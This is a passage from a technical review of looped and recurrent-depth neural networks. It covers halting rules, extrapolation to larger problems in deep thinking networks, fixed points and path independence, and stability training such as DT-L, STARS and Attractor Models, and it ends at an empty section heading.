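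They then froze the language model and trained only the gate, using the amount *I* by which each iteration reduced the error. The target probability of continuing is *σ*(50 × (*I* − 0.005)), where *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and no reduction gives 0.44, so the gate learns to continue fairly often even when an iteration doesn't help. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored about 66% with this gate at an average of 2.5 iterations, compared with about 64% without the extra gate training and 67% when it always ran all four iterations.

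Gates can also collapse in the other direction, toward always stopping early. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a loop to a frozen language model and tried several halting rules on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. With Adaptive Computation Time or PonderNet, the model stopped after one loop on every question, and changing the penalty's strength a hundredfold made no difference. Few questions benefited from more loops, so the general pressure to stop early outweighed those gains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither method was meant for a frozen model.

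Training the whole network does not guarantee a good gate. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that on binary addition, a PonderNet-style gate often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time, and its results depended on the order of the training data. A gate trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate on inputs outside the training range, and its results varied less between runs.

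Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated two possible problems, that the gate is bad at choosing a step and that there are no good steps to choose from. They trained small looped transformers on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations and allowed at most six iterations. Some models had a learned gate. Others had no gate, and training gave each iteration's error a fixed weight, with more weight on the early iterations. After training, they added a crude rule to the models without gates, which stopped them when the best answer scored far enough above the second best.

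The crude rule clearly outperformed the learned gates. It reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 iterations and 99% with about 1.6. Under the same prior, models with the simplest learned gate needed 2.8 iterations for 95% and never reached 98%. Those with a larger gate needed 3.6 iterations for 95%.

Popescu and colleagues then froze the models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on models trained with fixed weights but did not improve models trained with a gate. The fault therefore lies mainly in the latent states. Training with a gate had made the intermediate answers worse, and changing the stopping rule can't correct them.

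The case is weaker for Ouro itself. Popescu and colleagues compared its gate with simple rules on six benchmarks at two model sizes, using separate data to choose the rule and its threshold. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons, used fewer iterations in seven, and did both in three. Several of the differences are small. Overall, the gate and the simple rule performed about equally, which is a little disappointing for a gate with its own training stage.

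*RecurTrace* avoids the feedback between gate and model by keeping the original model frozen and giving its gate a more direct target. For each training example, Wang and colleagues checked whether any deeper loop would reduce the error by more than a set margin, then trained the gate to predict the result of that check. On MathQA, *RecurTrace* reached 56.9% with an average of 2.04 loops, compared with 54.7% for always running two.

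The stopping point depended largely on a rule that the model must run at least two loops. Without the rule, this gate also stopped mostly after one. With it, the model stopped at exactly two loops on 97.3% of questions and ran longer on only about 65 of 2,400. Among those, 56 answers changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, which accounts for the whole gain.

### Stopping when the state settles

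The simplest halting rule without a gate is to stop when the latent state changes by less than some threshold from one iteration to the next. In Ouro, Zhu and colleagues found that this rule came within one or two percentage points of their best gate at an average of two to three iterations.

The size of the change in the state can be a misleading signal for stopping if the state is circling at a steady speed. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) instead compares successive changes. Its rule stops the loop when the length of Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁ is below a threshold twice in a row, where Δₖ is the change in the state at iteration *k*. In a model the size of GPT-2, loosening the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly affected the predictions. Stopping on the size of the change alone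 made the predictions much worse at a threshold of 0.01.

Some of that advantage may come from requiring two hits in a row. At the angles that Pappone and colleagues report between successive changes, the difference between two changes of equal length is 0.84 to 1 times as long as either one. The two measures are therefore much the same size, and comparing successive changes would not by itself delay stopping by much. (A state that repeats a cycle forever may never pass either test.)

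A network can also keep updating its state long after it has found the answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a looped network that stops when its state stops changing. Near a solution, one component of the state oscillates and shrinks more slowly than the rest. Park and Rusch proved that such a component slows everything coupled to it. If it shrinks by a factor *r* at each iteration, getting within a small distance *δ* of the solution takes roughly log(1/*δ*) / −log(*r*) iterations.

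To test this, they started the network from states close to a solution, halved or removed the flipping component, left the rest of the state alone and let the network continue as usual. With the component removed, the network settled sooner, by about as many iterations as the theory predicted, and gave the same answer. But suppressing the flipping earlier, before the answer had stabilised, made the network less accurate, which suggests that flipping can be part of the computation early on and only delay settling later.

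Park and Rusch then built a network called QRR whose readout ignores certain rotations of the state, so that its halting test can ignore them too. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard 9 × 9 puzzles, QRR stopped after a median of 27 iterations and FPRM after 122. Of the runs that stopped, 0.1% of QRR's and 8.9% of FPRM's had a wrong answer. On mazes with a single solution, QRR was no faster, with a median of 42 iterations against FPRM's 36. The two networks also differ in how they update their states, so the halting test may not fully explain the Sudoku result.

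### Halting time as evidence of search

A network that searches should use more iterations on harder inputs because it has more possibilities to try, but other explanations also predict this pattern.

Parity involves no choice between alternatives. A network can solve it by tracking whether the count so far is odd or even, and a longer list takes more steps only because there is more to count.

Slow convergence can produce the same pattern. If each iteration halves the distance to a fixed point, the state covers 99% of the distance in seven iterations. If each iteration covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, it takes 44. A convergence test stops later on an input that converges slowly, which makes the input appear harder even though the network has evaluated no more candidates. FPRM shows that such delays occur in trained networks.

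A gate may also have learned to estimate difficulty from features such as expression length. In *RecurTrace*, at a threshold that allowed more loops, the model averaged 3.10 loops on questions it got wrong after one loop and 2.50 on the others. The gate was trained to predict whether more loops would reduce the error, so this pattern could appear regardless of what the loops compute.

The link between difficulty and time persists without a gate. The models that Popescu and colleagues trained with fixed weights never learned when to stop, yet their outputs stayed uncertain for more iterations on expressions with more operations. A learned halting policy therefore cannot be the only source of the link. The result does not favour search as an explanation, since evaluating a longer expression takes more steps of ordinary arithmetic.

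Halting time can follow the expected benefit of more computation more closely than the difficulty of the prediction. When Graves trained a network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, the network used no extra updates on random ID numbers. These numbers are about as hard to predict as any text, but more computation would not have improved the predictions.

Sudoku is a better place to look for learned search because hard puzzles often require a human or a conventional program to guess and backtrack. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran small looped networks called Tiny Recursive Models on 1,000 hard puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. For one version of the network, the share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5%. Among the puzzles solved after step 16, the median solution came at step 62.

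In these late solutions, the state kept changing by about the same amount at every step until the answer appeared. At that step, one part of the state changed far more than before, and then the changes became small. A state slowly converging to a fixed point would have made smaller and smaller changes beforehand, so slow convergence is a poor explanation of these long runs. The pattern is consistent with search, but also with a state that wanders until it happens to get close enough to reach the solution. The unsolved puzzles were no harder than the others according to their published difficulty ratings.

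A more direct test would give the network two versions of the same puzzle, each with one extra cell filled in. In the first version, the extra cell would rule out a wrong guess that otherwise takes a long time to refute. In the second, it would be a cell that simple deduction fills in at once. Both versions have the same number of blanks, so a difficulty estimate based on blanks would be the same for both. The researcher would switch off the halting rule and count the iterations until the correct answer appears and stays, so that neither the gate nor any settling after the answer affects the count. If the network tries guesses one after another, the extra cell in the first version should save many more iterations than the one in the second.

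Equal savings would count against the idea that the network tries guesses one at a time, but not against search in general. Breadth-first search explores all branches together, so attaching ten more dead ends to A in the six-node graph would not add any steps to its path to F. Unequal savings would also be inconclusive, because a hint might also make it easier for a wandering state to reach the solution. To distinguish search from wandering, a researcher would have to find the candidates in the latent state and change how the network evaluates them.

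## The view that repetition learns an algorithm that scales

The researchers who built deep thinking networks thought extra iterations help because training on easy problems can produce an algorithm, a procedure that solves every problem of one kind but takes longer on the big ones. For example, a child who has learned to carry in column addition can add fifty-digit numbers as well as two-digit ones, because every column needs the same step. If a repeated block has learned one such step, more iterations should let it solve harder problems without further training.

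In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked whether repetition learns an algorithm that scales, and wrote that they had no definitive answer. A year later Bansal and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, described a maze network that "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm". The view doesn't specify which algorithm is learned, so a network could fully confirm it without searching, for example by learning column addition, which doesn't compare alternatives.

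### Longer strings and larger mazes

The simplest of the original tasks was prefix sums, which means working out at each bit in a string whether the running total is odd (1) or even (0), so 1001 becomes 1110. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 40 and 44. For comparison, they trained feed-forward networks with the same kind and number of layers but separate weights for each block.

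At an effective depth of 48 layers, the recurrent networks solved 35% of the 40-bit strings and the feed-forward networks solved 23%. At 40 layers the two were nearly equal (25% and 22%). Sharing weights therefore helped little by itself, but running the recurrent networks for more iterations than in training raised their accuracy above 90%. Deeper feed-forward networks, with 132, 264 and 528 layers, fitted the training strings well, but none solved more than 53% of the 40-bit strings or 27% of the 44-bit strings.

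Extra iterations let information travel further, which is necessary because the last output depends on every bit before it. But reach alone isn't enough to solve the longer strings. A feed-forward network with 68 layers reaches exactly as far as the recurrent network does at 16 iterations, and it failed on those strings.

The intermediate outputs also look like those of an algorithm. When Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the readout after every iteration, the bits became certain in order, the last ones only at the end, much as they would in a loop written by a programmer.

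On mazes the pattern was similar but weaker. With 44 layers each, recurrent networks solved 30% of the 13 × 13 mazes and feed-forward networks solved 23%, counting any maze with a wrong pixel as a failure. In one maze, the output after four iterations showed two routes from an endpoint, and by the seventh only the correct one was left. This could be a search rejecting a candidate route, though filling in dead ends would produce the same outputs. By the ninth iteration, a few pixels of the finished answer had become wrong.

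### Overthinking

Those flipped pixels are a mild case of *overthinking*, a fall in accuracy when iteration continues after the network has reached the right answer. Column addition avoids this problem because a child can stop when the sum is finished. A network trained only to give the answer at iteration 30 has had no training in what to do at iteration 300. Schwarzschild and colleagues partly avoided the problem by scoring each network at the iteration where it was most confident.

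Bansal and colleagues mainly tried to fix overthinking. They used recall, which feeds the problem back in at every iteration, and the progressive loss, which trains the network from half-finished solutions. They also tested on much larger problems. The networks below trained on 32-bit strings, 9 × 9 mazes or easy chess puzzles, with at most 30 iterations. Each figure is the peak average accuracy. For networks with recall, the iteration at which accuracy peaked is in brackets.

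| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 96.2% (466) | 82.7% (999) | 82.1% (29) |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive loss | 97.1% (237) | 97.3% (984) | 82.7% (57) |

The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. One network solved an 801 × 801 maze, at an effective depth of about 100,000 layers.

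These averages leave out every network that failed to reach 99% accuracy on its own training problems. This excluded one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. The table therefore shows only how networks perform when training succeeds.

Recall helps so much because, without it, any error in the latent state is permanent. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the state after one iteration on 13 × 13 mazes. Accuracy fell to zero without recall, while networks with recall and the progressive loss still solved every maze and needed only about three more iterations on average.

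They also ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then used its latent state as the starting state for a network given a different maze. With recall and the progressive loss, the network solved the new maze in about 29 iterations, compared with 22 from a normal start. So the block keeps correcting the state to fit the problem rather than simply adding to what is already there.

Bansal and colleagues also flipped one input bit after a network had finished a 48-bit prefix sum. The network took longest to recover when the bit was near the beginning of the string, and recovery time fell linearly for bits closer to the end. A procedure that works from left to right would behave this way, because flipping bit 5 changes 44 of the outputs and flipping bit 45 changes only four.

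### Keeping the state under control

Recall lets a network correct errors, but it doesn't stop an iteration from enlarging the latent state. If the state grows by 5% per iteration, it is about four times as large after the 30 iterations of training, which is probably harmless. After 500 iterations it is about 40 billion times as large.

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, found that the layers inside recall networks typically could enlarge their input in this way. Their remedy, DT-L, limits the block's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor *K* by which one iteration can stretch the distance between two states:

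distance(*T*(*u*, *d*), *T*(*v*, *d*)) ≤ *K* × distance(*u*, *v*).

If *K* is below 1, any two states move closer together at every iteration and, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, converge to the same fixed point. To keep *K* below 1, DT-L divides the weights of each convolution by slightly more than the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. The usual shortcut connection around layers *B* outputs *x* + *B*(*x*), which can stretch distances even when *B* does not, so DT-L instead outputs the weighted average (1 − *γ*)*x* + *γB*(*x*), with a learned *γ* between 0 and 1.

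Bear and colleagues keep *K* only just below 1, because a block that shrinks differences strongly would also erase information as it travels across the problem. Over 100 iterations, a difference in the state shrinks to less than 0.003% of its size with *K* = 0.9, while up to 37% of it can remain with *K* = 0.99.

DT-L networks were much more reliable than recall networks. Bear and colleagues trained 30 of each with 32 values per position, where Bansal and colleagues had used 400. On 512-bit strings, 28 of the DT-L networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with only two of the recall networks. DT-L networks are guaranteed to settle, but they can settle on a wrong answer. When trained on 9 × 9 mazes, they often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so Bear and colleagues trained them on 17 × 17 mazes and tested them at 33 × 33, a much smaller jump than from 9 × 9 to 59 × 59.

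Another test was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The network never saw a good route in training and learned only from the lengths of its own routes. For 15 cities with symmetric distances, its routes averaged 4.0, against 7.5 for random routes and 2.9 for the greedy rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city. For 30 cities, the figures were 6.0, 15.0 and 3.5. The network had clearly learned something that carries over to larger problems, but it worked less well on them, with routes 72% longer than the greedy ones for 30 cities, compared with 40% longer for 15.

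*NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) instead controls the state with learned gates, which set how much of the old state to keep at each position. Its repeated block has a single convolutional layer and receives the problem at every iteration. NeuralSolver averaged 100% over ten training runs on both 512-bit strings and 59 × 59 mazes. It did not use progressive loss and showed no overthinking. The maze network has 53,000 weights, compared with 784,000 for the recall network. NeuralSolver also solved much longer strings after training on strings of only eight bits.

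Esteves and colleagues retrained the recall networks for comparison. With the progressive loss, they averaged 91% on the large mazes with a standard deviation of 27 points, which is about what nine perfect runs and one near-total failure would give. Esteves and colleagues then redrew the mazes with walls and corridors one pixel wide and retrained all the networks. NeuralSolver scored 99.97% on the larger mazes, while the recall networks scored 43% with the progressive loss and 47% without it. Some of the drop may come from training settings chosen for the original drawings. Even so, a maze-solving algorithm should work at any wall thickness, and whether training found one evidently depended on how thick the walls were.

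### Chess, where the board stays the same size

String and maze problems get harder as they get larger, but a chessboard always has 64 squares. Two iterations of four layers are enough to carry information from one edge of the board to the other, so any benefit from the fiftieth iteration must come from something other than carrying information farther across the board.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured difficulty with ratings from Lichess, a chess website that rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. They trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above it. The network has to mark the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. Schwarzschild and colleagues assumed that higher-rated puzzles need more computation, but openly doubted it. Many people can fail a puzzle just because the winning move looks absurd.

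Extra iterations help little on these puzzles. Bansal and colleagues found that networks with recall alone reached their peak accuracy, 82.1%, at iteration 29, which is within the range used in training. Adding the progressive loss moved the peak to iteration 57 and raised accuracy to 82.7%. On mazes, by contrast, the same kinds of network kept improving until almost the thousandth iteration. Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling on still harder puzzles. Bear and colleagues found the same ceiling with DT-L and noted that their networks had not fully learned the training puzzles either.

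The advantage over feed-forward networks may also be smaller than the 21 points Bansal and colleagues found. Esteves and colleagues trained their own feed-forward network, and it scored 77.0%, compared with 83.0% for the recall network with progressive loss and 84.3% for NeuralSolver. Most of the original gap may therefore reflect how well each team trained its feed-forward network.

The intermediate outputs are more suggestive of search. In one puzzle, the network gave every square equal confidence after the first iteration. By the fifteenth, it gave more confidence to several moves with one rook and to a queen move that would give check. Later its confidence concentrated on the rook, and then on the rook's destination. However, a network that recognises patterns with growing confidence would produce the same sequence, because the readout always gives every square a score. The outputs also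 don't show the opponent's replies, which a search through chess moves would have to consider.

Sorting the puzzles by the length of the winning line would be a better test than sorting them by rating. A gain mainly on long lines would be evidence that the extra iterations perform look-ahead, while an equal gain on one-move checkmates would be evidence of general refinement.

Games with boards that can grow would make the size test possible again. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) designs such a test, in which a recall network trains on small war-game maps and then plays on larger ones with more iterations. However, the system puts the network inside AlphaZero, which has a hand-written tree search. Success on larger maps would therefore show that the network's judgments of moves and positions scale,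 but not whether the network had learned to search.

### What a loop can represent

Mathematical results also support the view by showing that a repeated block can run algorithms. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) structures a transformer's input like a computer, with a region for memory, a list of commands and a pointer to the current command. Each pass through the layers carries out one command, so looping them runs the program.

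Attention isn't essential for this. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a 23-layer MLP, the plainest kind of neural network. The network can read, write, branch and run SUBLEQ, an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different command if the result is zero or less. Programmers can build any program from SUBLEQ alone.

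So a looped network could run breadth-first search, dead-end filling or the tree search of a chess program. But a proof that covers every program gives no reason to expect one program over another, and in these constructions people choose the weights instead of training the network.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions for particular problems show how few iterations a loop can need. For graph connectivity, the network first records which pairs of nodes have a direct link. At each iteration, it marks nodes *i* and *j* as connected if it has already connected both to some node *k*. Each iteration doubles the length of the paths it has covered. In the six-node graph, it starts with the links A–C, C–E and E–F, finds A–E at the first iteration and A–F at the second.

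The repeated block has only two layers, with 17 before it and one after. But the construction needs an extra token as workspace for every triple of nodes, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes. There is no obvious reason why training would produce this layout.

Doubling works for prefix sums too. A network that has computed whether each pair of bits contains an odd number of 1s can combine those results to cover groups of four, then eight, and nine rounds cover 512 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a general version for *regular languages*, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The architecture of the deep thinking networks rules out algorithms like this however they are trained, because information moves about five positions per iteration. A 512-bit string therefore needs at least about 100 iterations,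 and the best networks took 237.

Doubling also has limits. If a standard conjecture is true, a network whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as computing the output of a logic circuit.

### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such efficient solutions. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track five objects through repeated shuffles. Each doubling of the sequence length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four their theory requires, so training can evidently find solutions that use depth efficiently. But these were ordinary transformers with separate weights in each layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether training finds a single block that works when repeated.

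Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained looped transformers on tasks for which they could write down in advance a step that solves the task when repeated. For binary addition, the step adds each column without carrying, works out the carries and shifts them along one place. Repeating this step n + 1 times completes any sum of two n-digit numbers. The network was never shown the intermediate results, but it did receive the number of iterations for each training example.

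Much of the networks' ability to generalise to longer problems comes from matching the number of iterations to the number of digits. A seven-digit problem has to be correct after seven iterations and an eight-digit problem after eight, so the same block must produce finished answers after many different numbers of iterations. After training on fewer than 20 digits, the networks were nearly perfect on parity at more than 40 digits, and on copying and addition at ten digits beyond the training limit. Transformers that always looped 20 times generalised less well.

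Fan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the true number of steps is a limitation. In their experiments, the model learned which step to repeat, but people specified how many times to repeat it. Deep thinking networks do not need this number, although their convolutions help in another way by applying the same local rule at every position.

Looping might also improve extrapolation for reasons unrelated to any particular algorithm. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) finds that a looped attention layer is more accurate than a single attention layer on artificial sequences longer than those in training. The paper attributes this to flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly affect the error. A network at a flat minimum could still have learned an algorithm, but if this explanation is right, a modest gain on longer inputs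 is weak evidence that a network has learned a procedure that works for every length.

A network can do well on problems larger than those it trained on without having learned an algorithm that scales. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues replaced the progressive loss with one that penalises long running times. The resulting networks solved over 99% of their training mazes and 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes, but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

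Looking inside a network can provide evidence that accuracy alone cannot. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines three-layer looped transformers trained on inputs of up to 12 steps through a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by named relations. At each step, a cue in the latent state selects the next relation, and a shared computation follows it to the next entity. The same mechanism continues past the twelfth step: replacing the part of the state that supplies the cue cut accuracy at the fourteenth step to 9.4%, so the network still relied on that cue beyond its training range. This is good evidence of a learned procedure that scales, at least over a modest distance. However, the procedure only follows a given sequence of relations and does not choose between alternatives.

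## The view that repetition settles on an answer

A network can gain from extra iterations without working through a procedure. Each iteration may move its latent state closer to a stable point that encodes the solution. On this view, the network does not use the extra iterations to try more alternatives. Bansal and colleagues suggested that their maze networks work this way, which would explain why a network that starts from another maze's final state still solves the maze it is given. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text and treats arrival at a stable state as the end of the reasoning.

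### Fixed points and limit cycles

In the earlier example, a network averages its state *u*, a single number, with the problem *d*. If *d* is 4, each iteration replaces *u* with 0.5*u* + 2, and the state approaches 4 from any start. From 10, it goes to 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on. The number 4 is a *fixed point* because 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. Each iteration halves the distance to 4, so a start farther from 4 needs only a few more iterations.

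Now suppose each iteration replaces *u* with 4 − *u*. A state that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and 3 forever. This is a *limit cycle*, a set of states that the network repeats in order. If the readout computes (*u* − 2)², it gives 1 for both states, so the answer stays the same while the state keeps changing.

Under the rule 4 − *u*, the result depends on the starting state. A state that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 4, and the readout gives 4 instead of 1. A network is *path independent* if it reaches the same final behaviour from every starting state, as 0.5*u* + 2 does. That behaviour can be a cycle, as long as every starting state leads to the same cycle.

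Real networks can cycle in many ways without changing their answer. The readout of a deep thinking network reduces 128 values per pixel to two, so many different states give the same solution. Knutson and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not push the repeated block toward any one of these states over another.

### Deep equilibrium networks

Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced deep equilibrium networks in 2019. The output of these networks depends only on a state *u* that satisfies *u* = *T*(*u*, *d*), where *T* is the shared block and *d* is the problem, so any method that finds this state will work.

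Plain iteration can find a fixed point, but a root finder is often faster. It solves *T*(*u*, *d*) − *u* = 0, using earlier estimates of *u* to calculate the next one. For 0.5*u* + 2, the difference is 2 at *u* = 0 and 1 at *u* = 2. A straight line through those two values reaches zero at *u* = 4, which is the fixed point. For 4 − *u*, the same method finds the fixed point at 2, which plain iteration never reaches unless it starts there.

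Training has to determine how the fixed point moves when a weight changes. Write the rule as *au* + *b*, with weights *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2. The fixed point *u*\* satisfies *u*\* = *au*\* + *b*. Differentiating both sides with respect to *b* gives

d*u*\*/d*b* = *a* · d*u*\*/d*b* + 1, so d*u*\*/d*b* = 1/(1 − *a*) = 2.

Raising *b* from 2 to 2.1 moves the fixed point from 4 to 4.2. *Implicit differentiation* calculates this effect using only the fixed point, so training doesn't have to store the intermediate states, and memory use stays the same however many iterations the solver takes.

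In a full network, *a* becomes a large matrix *J* that describes how each number in the new state depends on each number in the old one. The factor 1/(1 − *a*) becomes the inverse matrix (*I* − *J*)⁻¹, which is expensive to compute. Many networks therefore use an approximation based on the series

1/(1 − *a*) = 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + …

In the example, the first term alone gives 1, which has the right sign but half the right size. Backpropagating through the last *k* iterations near a fixed point keeps the first *k* terms of the series. Huginn's training uses eight iterations, which would give 1.99 in the example. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* uses this series to explain why such truncated training works, though the truncated gradient matches the full one only once the state has nearly settled.

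### Path independence and harder problems

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes that path independence determines which networks benefit from extra iterations. A path-independent network settles on the same answer whatever state it starts from. If its state has gone wrong by iteration 30, further iterations can correct it, because the wrong state is just another starting point. In a path-dependent network, the error may persist.

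To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran a network on two problems, starting each from a state of zeros. They then swapped the final states and ran the network again, so that each problem started from the other's result. Their *asymptotic alignment score* is the average cosine similarity between each problem's final states from the two runs. A score of 1 means each problem's two final states point in the same direction.

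Swapped states might happen to be easy starts, so Anil and colleagues also used an optimizer to search for the most damaging one. On 13 × 13 mazes, one network kept its score of 1.00 and its perfect accuracy under this attack. Another network had a score of 0.32 and solved 87% of the mazes from the usual start, but the attack cut its score to 0.09 and its accuracy to zero.

Networks with higher scores also extrapolated better. Anil and colleagues trained prefix-sum networks with different depths, learning rates and solvers on 32-bit strings, then tested them on strings of up to 256 bits with a budget of 512 solver steps. They describe the correlation between score and accuracy as strong, but show it in scatter plots without giving a coefficient. The correlation was clearest when the networks had plenty of iterations. Path-dependent networks got worse with extra iterations even on problems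 of the size they had trained on.

A correlation like this could arise because some training runs simply go better than others. Anil and colleagues therefore retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks in several ways:

- **Random starts:** half of the training examples began from random noise instead of zeros.
- **Random depth:** the number of iterations varied during training.
- **Alignment penalty:** the loss increased when different starts led to similar final states.

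Random starts and random depth raised both the score and the accuracy, while the penalty lowered both. Some networks trained with random starts did badly at their training depth, which was as low as six layers, but became almost perfect on 64-bit strings when they ran for longer.

These experiments make a causal link more likely but don't isolate it. Random depth directly trains a network to answer after different numbers of iterations, which could help whether or not the network becomes path independent. The penalty pushes final states apart, which may simply make them harder for the readout to decode. Random starts are the cleanest test of the three because they don't change the target or the number of iterations.

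A network could be path independent even if its state never stopped moving. On some mazes, plain iteration ended in a small limit cycle, with each step changing the state by about 0.5% to 1.5% of its size, and the network still gave the right answer. Knutson and colleagues later found no correlation between how the state of a maze network finally behaved and the network's accuracy. When a prefix-sum network's state diverged, both its alignment score and its accuracy were usually low. Disagreement between runs from different starting states can therefore flag a probable mistake without an answer key.

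The alignment score measures only where the state ends up. A network could get a perfect score by adding bits from left to right, by filling in dead ends or by searching, as long as it keeps correcting its state against the problem.

### Training for stability

Researchers disagree about whether looped language models should have fixed points. Some teams use a small, fixed number of iterations and ignore the question, while others train the state to settle and then run more iterations. According to *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), Huginn's state settles and Ouro's does not.

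Looped transformers can settle on wrong answers, as the DT-L networks can. Yang, Han and colleagues trained one-layer looped transformers on four-digit addition with four iterations, and varied where the layer rescales its numbers. When the layer rescaled only the input to each update, the state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. When it rescaled the whole state after the update, the state stayed bounded but settled at values that gave poor answers.

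The proposed remedy, STARS, randomizes the number of iterations and penalizes the block's *spectral radius*, the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks per iteration in the long run. The spectral radius is 0.5 for the rule 0.5*u* + 2, and 1 for 4 − *u*, where a disturbance never shrinks. If it is below 1 at a fixed point, nearby states return to that point. Finding it exactly would take too much computation, so STARS roughly estimates it at the current state for each training example.

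A network trained with STARS stayed at 100% accuracy on addition however long it ran. The results were weaker when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Ouro model on 400,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
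| STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS halved the drop between four and eight iterations but did not remove it. Training had included runs of up to 16 iterations, so eight was within the trained range. If the state had settled on a correct answer by the fourth iteration, the next four would not have changed that answer.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* uses the key-value cache to test whether the state settles. If the state has settled by the last iteration, the keys and values from that iteration should work in place of those from all the earlier ones. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model always trained with five iterations, this replacement cut accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 21.2%. With the same replacement, a model trained with Huginn's random iteration counts scored 47.6%.

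The paper's own method learns how often to train at each iteration count. It favours counts at which the model predicts well, with a bonus for keeping the counts varied. It scored 47.9% with the bonus and 36.5% without it. Each model was trained only once, so the 0.3-point lead over Huginn's method means little, but the gap between fixed and varied counts is hard to attribute to chance.

Limiting backpropagation can also make a state settle, even without varied iteration counts. The paper also trained models that always ran five iterations but backpropagated through only the last two. Running these models for 64 iterations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 2%. With backpropagation through all five, the rise was over 25%.

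If only the endpoint matters, a model might be able to skip the iterations and predict the endpoint directly. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* trained a small network without a loop to predict the settled state for a prompt, then applied one ordinary iteration to refine the prediction. Generation still used all five iterations. In the largest model, GSM8K accuracy fell from 47.9% to 32.9%, about the same as stopping after two iterations on the prompt. The average drop on seven other tests grew with model size, from 1.0 to 4.5 points. A shallow network evidently struggles to replace what the iterations compute, even though the fixed point may not depend on the path taken to reach it.

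*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) introduces Attractor Models, whose iterations have far less work to do. An ordinary transformer proposes an output, and a second, usually smaller module refines it until it nearly stops changing. The second module receives the original proposal at every iteration. Training uses only the first term of the series for the implicit gradient. In a small test, using the full gradient lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and took 4.8 times as much memory.

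The main comparison is with Parcae, a looped language model whose design limits how much its state can grow. At 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model had a perplexity of 15.2 on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 19.7 for Parcae and 22.4 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on twice as much text, did worse than the Attractor Model on Lambada (17.3) but slightly better on general text (11.95 against 12.09).

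Parcae kept improving until about eight iterations. The Attractor Model was at its best after one, and almost as good with none. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this *equilibrium internalization*, meaning that training moves the proposal so close to the fixed point that little remains to refine. The model therefore needs little compute to run, but gains almost nothing from more iterations. The tests covered text prediction and general benchmarks, where few items may need a long computation.

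On puzzles, the advantage of solving for a fixed point depended on model size. With 27 million parameters, an Attractor Model solved 91.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while a Tiny Recursive Model of the same size solved none. With 7 million parameters each, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 74.7% and the Attractor Model 54.3%.

### Settling can be a search

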